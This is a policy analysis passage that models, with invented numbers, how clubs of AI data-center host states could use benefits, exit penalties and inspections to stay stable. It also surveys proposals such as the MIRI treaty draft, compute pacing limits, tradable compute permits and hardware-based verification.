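Suppose the agreement has ten identical members, and membership is worth $1.5 billion a year to each. The United States threatens each member with $3 billion a year in trade losses if it stays and offers it $1 billion a year to leave. Without an exit penalty, a member would be $2.5 billion a year better off outside. Suppose instead that each remaining member imposes a penalty of $333 million a year on any country that leaves. The first country to leave would face nine penalties totaling about $3 billion a year, more than it would gain by leaving, so it stays.

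Washington can still break up the group cheaply. If it raises its offer to one country by a little over $500 million, that country will leave. The next would face only eight penalties, totaling $2.67 billion, and would need about $170 million extra. The third would face seven, totaling $2.33 billion, which is less than the $2.5 billion it gains by leaving, so it would accept the original offer, and the others would follow.

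A larger exit penalty would make it more expensive for Washington to buy members off. But it would also deter governments from joining, since their successors might want to leave, and enforcing it would harm the remaining members' own trade. In the proposal for these penalties, conviction matters more, because ministers who believed that even the best outcome of the race was domination by the United States would be hard to buy off. A host club that asked only for inspections could not expect such conviction from its members, though Washington would also have less reason to pay to break it up.

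### Starting with the two rivals

MIRI's draft begins with the United States and China, which would probably be the last countries to join the middle-power agreement. The two would form an Executive Council that decides by consensus, and other countries would join later. The draft would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and require approval for runs above 10²². According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ operations by 2025, so the draft would ban training at the frontier.

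Countries outside the agreement would find it very hard to get chips, because exporters would normally refuse to sell to them. Sales between members would normally go ahead under supervision. Chipmaking equipment would face tighter restrictions, even between members, because a country might join, build factories and then leave. Outsiders could still rent monitored chips in member countries, though the coalition could end that access too. If an outsider tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, launch cyberattacks or limited military strikes.

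MIRI's proposal also includes rewards. Members could use the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial purposes, and richer members would give poorer ones technical help. Small countries might otherwise hesitate to join, because the expense of monitoring outsiders would be large relative to their economies. MIRI expects the United States and China to do much of the monitoring in the early years, when the most countries are still outside.

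As founders, the United States and China would have the leverage that the middle powers lack at the start. Together they have most of the world's AI computing power, and few countries could retaliate against both. They could also enforce a heavy exit penalty. A departing country would have to give 12 months' notice and first surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. This might keep a small member from leaving, but nobody could easily make the United States or China comply.

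The design therefore depends on both the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the rules elsewhere, another country would probably reach the frontier in a couple of years. They acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to stop.

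In polling cited in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, 64 percent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill to ban developing superintelligence. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares an American-Chinese agreement to the Second World War alliance between the Western powers and the Soviet Union, which put aside their hostility to defeat Germany. Those governments could see the enemy's armies, whereas MIRI accepts that the danger from superintelligence is less clear and hopes it will become clear in time.

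Host states would get strong inspections under this plan but little control over them. A training run that needed approval could start only after American and Chinese inspectors at the site had both agreed in writing. A host state such as Finland would have no vote on the Executive Council unless the founders expanded it.

A host that could not join for diplomatic reasons might still be able to take part. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts international inspections of its nuclear facilities under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for Taiwan's chip industry. They also mention moving important AI infrastructure to third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if its owner's government withdrew from the agreement. A host that both rivals trusted could offer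 this safeguard, but it would have to be willing to seize a superpower's data center.

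## A worked example: five host states decide whether to join

A simple game can test the benefits and penalties of the earlier proposals together. Five identical host states each decide whether to join a club that inspects data centers. The numbers are invented, so a government could use the game to learn which combinations of benefits and penalties would sustain a club, but not what an inspection would cost.

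Each member's inspections are worth d = 0.5 to every host, inside or outside the club, because a safer data center lowers the risk for all of them. Membership costs a host c = 10, which covers the inspectors and the projects that go elsewhere. A member receives a benefit b that outsiders do not get, and each member imposes a penalty k on each outsider. In a club of m members, the yearly results are:

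Member: md + b − c

Outsider: md − km

A member that leaves saves c. It gives up b and the value of its own inspections, and the remaining m − 1 members each penalize it. It therefore stays if

d + b + k(m − 1) ≥ c

If there is no club, every host's result is zero.

### Four versions of the club

| Benefit and penalty | Each host's result if all five join | Result for one host that leaves | What happens |
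|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0, k = 0 | −7.5 | 2.0 | Nobody joins |
| b = 8, k = 0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | Nobody joins |
| b = 3, k = 2 | −4.5 | −6.0 | Nobody leaves alone, but all are worse off than with no club |
| b = 8, k = 2 | 0.5 | −6.0 | The full club is stable and all gain |

Without a benefit for joining or a penalty for staying out, the five hosts have no reason to form a club. If all five join, each gains 2.5 in safety at a cost of 10. The inspections could still be worthwhile for the world. One host's inspections are worth 2.5 to the five hosts combined, so they would justify their cost if people in other countries gained at least 7.5. Those countries would then have a reason to help pay for the hosts' membership benefit.

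With a benefit of 8 and no penalty, all five would be better off in a full club than with no club. But a host that left would save 10 and give up only 8.5, so it would gain 1.5 by leaving. Every other member could make the same calculation, and the club would fall apart.

With a benefit of 3 and a penalty of 2, the hosts can get stuck in a club that leaves all five worse off than if it had never existed. A host that leaves alone falls from −4.5 to −6, so it stays. The hosts would not form this club by joining one at a time, because only the fifth would want to join. But they could end up in it if the benefit shrank after they had joined, for instance if Washington stopped honoring a promise to supply chips. The club also fails the stricter test that Nordhaus uses, because three members that left together would each improve from −4.5 to −3. His own simulations contain milder cases of the same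 problem. In 69 of the 600 combinations of region and regime, the region ended up worse off than without cooperation.

With a benefit of 8 and a penalty of 2, the full club passes both tests. Each member gets 0.5, a host that leaves on its own gets −6, and no group does better by leaving.

The penalty is useful only within a fairly narrow range of benefits. Below a benefit of 7.5, a full club makes its members worse off, and a penalty can only keep them in it. At 9.5 or more, hosts join without the threat of a penalty. Between those values, a full club makes its members better off but does not last without the penalty. These figures are net of what members spend to provide the benefit. If each member spent 2 a year to provide a benefit worth 8 to itself, the net benefit would be 6, and the club would no longer be worth joining.

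### Who goes first

Even the successful club starts badly for its founder.

| Number of members | Each member's result | Each outsider's result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| 2 | −1.0 | −3.0 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −4.5 |
| 4 | 0 | −6.0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | None left |

A lone founder loses 1.5 compared with having no club. A second host then gets −1.5 outside the club or −1 inside, so it joins. The third, fourth and fifth have even stronger reasons to join. But if one host joined each year, the founder would lose 3 in total before the club was complete and need another six years to recover that loss.

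A government facing an election might not wait ten years to break even. The hosts could avoid this wait by signing an agreement that took effect only after the fourth signature, when members break even. The fifth host would then join to escape the penalties. Nordhaus leaves open how a club would start, and mentions both a large founding conference and a small group that sets the rules and invites others.

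Real hosts would also differ in how much membership costs them. Suppose one of the five builds unusually quickly and attracts more projects, so membership costs it 12 instead of 10. In the full club it would lose 1.5 a year. The penalty would keep it from leaving, but the other four could also each pay it 0.4 a year, which would leave all five with a gain. If its cost were 13, it would lose 2.5 a year, and the others' combined gain of 2 would be too small to cover that loss.

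### Retaliation from outside

The five hosts might also face retaliation from a powerful country that disliked the club. If it imposes a loss of R on each host for as long as that host is a member, each host in the full club gets 0.5 − R. If R is above 0.5, all five would be better off dissolving the club. But a host that leaves on its own faces penalties from the other four, so it stays until R exceeds 6.5.

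| Hosts that leave together | Retaliation above which they gain by leaving |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 0.5 |

Between 0.5 and 6.5, the club survives only if its members can't coordinate their departure. Five governments could easily coordinate, so 0.5 is probably the better guide to whether the club would survive. A club could let a majority suspend the penalties during a trade dispute, so that members aren't trapped. But the retaliating country would then know in advance that it needed to persuade only three of the five.

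Retaliation is most effective while the club is small. A lone founder can't attract a second member if R is above 0.5. Two founders can attract a third if R is at most 2.5, and four members can attract a fifth if R is at most 6.5. The draft State Department letter on rival initiatives would work at the early stage, when a modest threat is enough. An agreement that took effect with four members at once would be much harder to stop, though the members could still jointly decide to give up.

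### Penalties that cost the members

So far, the example has assumed that members lose nothing by penalizing an outsider. A small tariff might even earn them money, but many of the penalties available to host states would hurt both sides. Suppose a member loses 1 for each outsider it penalizes, which is half the loss it inflicts. Cai and colleagues tested the same proportion in their climate model.

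If one host leaves the full club, each of the other four gets 0 if it does nothing and −1 if it imposes the penalty. The leaver's return would be worth 0.5 a year to each of them, which could make up for the loss from a year of penalties within two years. But a penalty from one member is enough to make the leaver want to return, so each of the four would prefer that another member impose it. If the leaver expects nobody to act, it is better off outside, as it would be if the club offered only benefits.

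One remedy is to make trade restrictions a condition of certification, as Trager and his co-authors proposed. Under that rule, a member that refused to penalize the leaver would become an outsider itself and get −4.5 instead of −1, so it would impose the penalty. The rule works as long as at least three members remain. With only two, each would have three outsiders to penalize and would do better to leave.

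The cost also makes the club harder to start. A host that joined a lone founder would have to help penalize the other three and would end up with −4, compared with −1.5 if it stayed out. The club would need two founders before a third host wanted to join.

Members could lose less when they penalize a host for leaving if they used smaller penalties. In the full club, a total penalty of 1.5 is enough to keep a host from leaving, so the other four could threaten 0.4 each and risk losing only 0.2 each. This makes the threat more believable but the club more fragile. If one member left anyway, perhaps after a change of government, each remaining member would face only three penalties, which would be too small in total to keep it in.

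### When safety depends on the least careful developer

The game assumes that each new member adds the same amount of safety. This is reasonable if the five states host different developers whose accidents are independent. If each site has a 2 percent yearly chance of a serious accident, halving that chance at one site helps about equally whether or not the other four do the same.

The assumption fails for theft. Suppose all five data centers hold a copy of the same model's weights. A thief needs only one copy, so guarding four sites well achieves almost nothing if the fifth is easy to enter. Economists call this kind of protection a weakest-link good, because everyone's safety depends on the weakest contribution.

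Relocation can have the same effect. If a reckless developer moves its training to the one country without inspections, the inspections in the other four do not make its work any safer.

To represent this in the game, suppose the hosts gain nothing in safety until all five have joined, and 2.5 each once they have. With a benefit of 8 and no penalty, the full club is now stable. A host that left would end the safety gain for all five, itself included, and its result would fall from 0.5 to 0. But in a club of four, each member would lose 2, so one refusal would prevent the club from forming. The last host could also demand a lot in return for joining, because its membership would be worth 2.5 to each of the other four.

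The least careful developer might also be outside all five countries. Then even a full club would not make its members safer, and with a benefit of 8, each would lose 2 a year. A penalty of 2 would still keep them from leaving one at a time. The United States and China together have most of the world's AI compute, so a club of other hosts could easily be in this position. Its benefit would have to cover the whole cost of membership, however well its inspections worked.

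An outsider's accident could harm members even if it never reached their territory. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a statement by AI researchers from around the world, compares AI with nuclear energy and space shuttles, where highly publicized incidents made people uneasy and slowed adoption. A careful developer in Finland could lose customers because of an accident at a careless one elsewhere. Members therefore have a reason to help outsiders become safer rather than only penalize them.

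### A single number to agree on

Every version of the game treats the membership obligation as fixed, but governments would have to negotiate it. With Nordhaus's carbon price, they would negotiate a single number, and they could agree on one even if they preferred different prices. When he set the worldwide damage at $25 a ton, the regions' preferred prices ranged from $9 for South Africa to $40 for the Middle East, with the United States at $28. Each region would accept up to about twice its preferred price rather than have no price, so a modest price was acceptable to all of them.

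AI has no agreed equivalent. In late 2026, developers and researchers were discussing how to "pace" AI, meaning to deliberately slow the arrival of more capable models. Leicht complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that nobody knew what this would mean in practice, but the discussion has produced several numbers that a host club could consider.

The simplest option is a limit on the computing operations used to train a model. According to Belfield, 10²⁶ operations had become a standard threshold for extra scrutiny by 2025, and only a few companies could train a model with that many, once or twice a year. A host could estimate the operations from the number of chips and how long they ran. But better algorithms let developers train equally capable models with fewer operations, so a club that inspected only training runs above a fixed threshold could miss some of the most capable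 models.

A limit could instead depend on how good the model is. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. He wants developers to agree on a level they will not go below until they have better ways to understand and monitor AI behavior. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commentator who considers this much better than counting compute, because so much of the progress comes from using compute more efficiently.

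Perplexity has its own difficulties. Models read text in fragments called tokens, and Anthropic's models divide each word into more tokens than OpenAI's do. This makes Anthropic's perplexity look lower in raw comparisons, as Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for the difference would be easy. A more serious weakness is that perplexity describes a model after its first stage of training, so a limit based on it would not restrict the second stage, in which developers teach the model skills such as writing code. In response, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published the company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but warned that the measure has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. A host government also can't learn a model's perplexity by inspecting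 the building.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the share of a company's compute that goes into making AI more capable. In its example, a company uses 64 percent of its compute for this research, and the limit would shift most of that to serving customers and safety work. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (AI systems rapidly building better ones) by a year.

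This number would be easy to negotiate, but a company could meet it by moving its research outside the club. If it did all its research there, every member would see a share close to zero, while the company's worldwide share stayed at 64 percent. The cap would therefore have to cover the company's compute everywhere, and hosts would have to require its worldwide records as a condition of the permit.

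Another simple limit would be a deployment lag, which would make a company wait a fixed number of months before using a new model in its own AI research. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, think a cap on research compute is about as good as a lag or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a legal "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. Anthropic already applies a 14-day version internally, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*. Hosts could copy the idea, but they would again need to know what a company did at its other sites.

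### Tradable compute permits

Several writers would borrow emissions trading instead of the carbon price. In Joel Christoph's proposal for the World Economic Forum, a regulator decides which training runs are high-stakes and limits the total compute available for them. Developers need permits for the compute they use and can trade those permits. Independent evaluators judge each developer's safeguards, and a developer with weak safeguards needs more permits for the same run.

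Suppose a training run uses 100 units of compute and permits cost $1 million each. A developer with strong safeguards might need 0.8 permits per unit and pay $80 million, while a careless one needs 1.5 per unit and pays $150 million. If the careless developer trained one such model a year, it could save $70 million a year on permits by matching the other's safeguards. A flat limit on compute creates no such incentive.

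Christoph would use the revenue from permit auctions to help countries that lack auditors and evaluation facilities. Members could also recognize one another's audits. Both would count as member-only benefits if the club kept them from outsiders. He accepts that compute is not the same as harm, and that developers might split a large run into pieces to stay below the threshold. In the early years of the EU's carbon market, governments issued too many permits and the price crashed.

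A much larger version appears in Plan A, a scenario by Thomas Larsen and colleagues in which a consortium of countries caps the production of robots and compute. Companies buy tradable permits at auction, and governments distribute the revenue to citizens. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) treats this as a tax on capital combined with a basic income, and notes that it would be harder to evade than an ordinary tax because companies would pay before they built anything. In the scenario, the American cap in 2032 is 80 million robots and computing power equal to 5 billion H100 chips, about 400 times the capacity of the 60 largest data-center sites known in July 2026.

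Dividing such a cap among countries would bring back the difficulty that Nordhaus wanted to avoid. A review of the scenario, *plan a by ai 2040*, predicts that this would be the hardest part to negotiate because there is no Schelling point, an outcome that everyone would naturally settle on. Each of the five hosts would want more permits so that it could have more data centers. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) also proposes tradable permits, but its aim is to make AI more efficient and sustainable, so it would not settle how many permits each host should get under a cap meant for safety.

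The hosts could avoid dividing a quantity by agreeing on a minimum permit price and letting each government keep what it collected. They would then have a single number to negotiate again. But unlike a ton of carbon dioxide, a unit of compute does different amounts of damage depending on who uses it. Members would therefore need common rules for judging safeguards. Otherwise, a host could attract projects by giving every developer the lowest risk rating.

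A less ambitious obligation might suit hosts better. The club could set the share of computing time on members' territory that a company must explain to an independent auditor. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost any limit on AI research needs such reports, since a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored compute. A host can check the share explained within its own territory. A site with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so if the company's records cover only 60 million, including idle time, about 17 percent is unaccounted for. Members could begin with a modest share and raise it as auditing improved.

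This obligation would not make any training run safer by itself, but most hosts could accept it at low cost. In the game, a lower cost helps more to keep the club together than a heavier penalty does, because it also makes members better off. The hosts could add limits later, once they knew what their data centers were doing.

### Catching a member that cheats

A member might secretly stop inspecting while keeping its benefits. In the club with a benefit of 8 and a penalty of 2, an honest member gets 0.5. A cheat that nobody catches gets 10, because it does no inspecting but still receives the benefit and the safety that the other four provide. If the others catch it and treat it as an outsider for the year, it gets −6. A member therefore does better on average by cheating unless the chance of being caught is at least 59 percent. Without the penalty, even certain detection would not deter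 cheating, because an expelled host would get 2, which is more than the 0.5 an honest member gets.

The government that runs the inspections may itself want to cheat if a company has promised it a large project. Inspectors from other member states would be more reliable, but they would need something to check.

In Dean and Larsen's (2026) plan, companies log the user, model, data and computing time for every job that runs on their chips, and an auditor checks the log. In the full version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, they admit that their basic method would not withstand a company determined to get around it, but they think extra measures could keep the error to about 6 percent even then. If that means 6 percent of all compute, a company that reported using 15 percent for capability research might be using 21 percent. A club should not expect such audits to detect small violations.

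Hardware could make the records harder to falsify. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes AI chips with an added processor that can prove what the chip has been doing. An international body would oversee their production, keep a register of chips and data centers, and test a random sample. Intelligence agencies would look for secret sites, as they already do for nuclear programs.

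The odds of catching a violation depend heavily on how many devices it involves. If inspectors test one device in a thousand and 1,000 have been tampered with, they have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one, which is just enough to deter cheating in the game. The chance is over 99 percent for 5,000 devices but less than 10 percent for 100. Sampling would therefore work well against a large secret training run, which needs many chips, and badly against theft, since a single compromised device may be enough to extract a model.

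Small hosts might also distrust the checking system if it came from the country that sold them the chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each supply a processor for the same device, and the device would lock if the processors disagreed. A host that belonged to neither bloc could trust the result as long as it did not expect the blocs to conspire.

### Comparing the benefits and penalties

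In the game, the hosts can choose any benefit and any penalty, but in practice another government controls some of the strongest ones, and outsiders can copy some that the hosts control. A jointly built model might offer a larger benefit. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) argues that mid-sized economies could probably pool enough compute to build frontier models within a few years, though keeping up afterwards would take much more investment. The ratings below assume that neither the United States nor China has joined the club.

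| Benefit or penalty | Do hosts control it? | Can it exclude or hurt outsiders? | What it costs members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-track approval | Mostly, if they can also speed up grid connections | Hardly, because any country can copy it | Little |
| Accepting one another's inspections | Yes | Yes, but it matters mainly to companies that build in several member states | Very little |
| Priority use of reserved compute | Partly, through permit conditions | Yes | Little at market prices, a lot if the compute is free |
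| A jointly built model | Partly, because most members import their chips | Yes | An enormous investment |
| Government purchases from inspected sites | Yes | Yes | A narrower choice of suppliers |
| Money and technical help | Yes | Yes | A moderate amount, mostly from richer members |
| Access to AI chips | No, the US government decides | Yes, strongly | Dependence on Washington |
| Guaranteed access to frontier models | No, developers and the US government decide | Weakly, while the models are on open sale | Possible pressure to adopt American rules |
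| Uniform tariff | Only if the EU or another large market joins | Yes, if the outsider trades heavily with members | Little or nothing at a low rate, a lot in a trade war |
| Charge on AI services from uninspected sites | Only if members have large markets | Partly, because companies can serve members from inspected sites | Higher prices for users and the work of tracing services |
| Ban on outsiders' AI services | Yes | Yes, if the outsider sells many AI services | The loss of the best models |
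| Export controls on memory or chipmaking machines | Only if a supplier joins | Strongly for chip producers, weakly for other hosts | Lost sales and the risk of retaliation for the supplier |
| Suspending approvals for a company that refuses inspection | Yes | It hurts the company, not the outside state | Some lost investment |
| Shutting down data centers | Legally, yes | It hurts some developers, but may send business to outside hosts | Lost investment for years afterwards |
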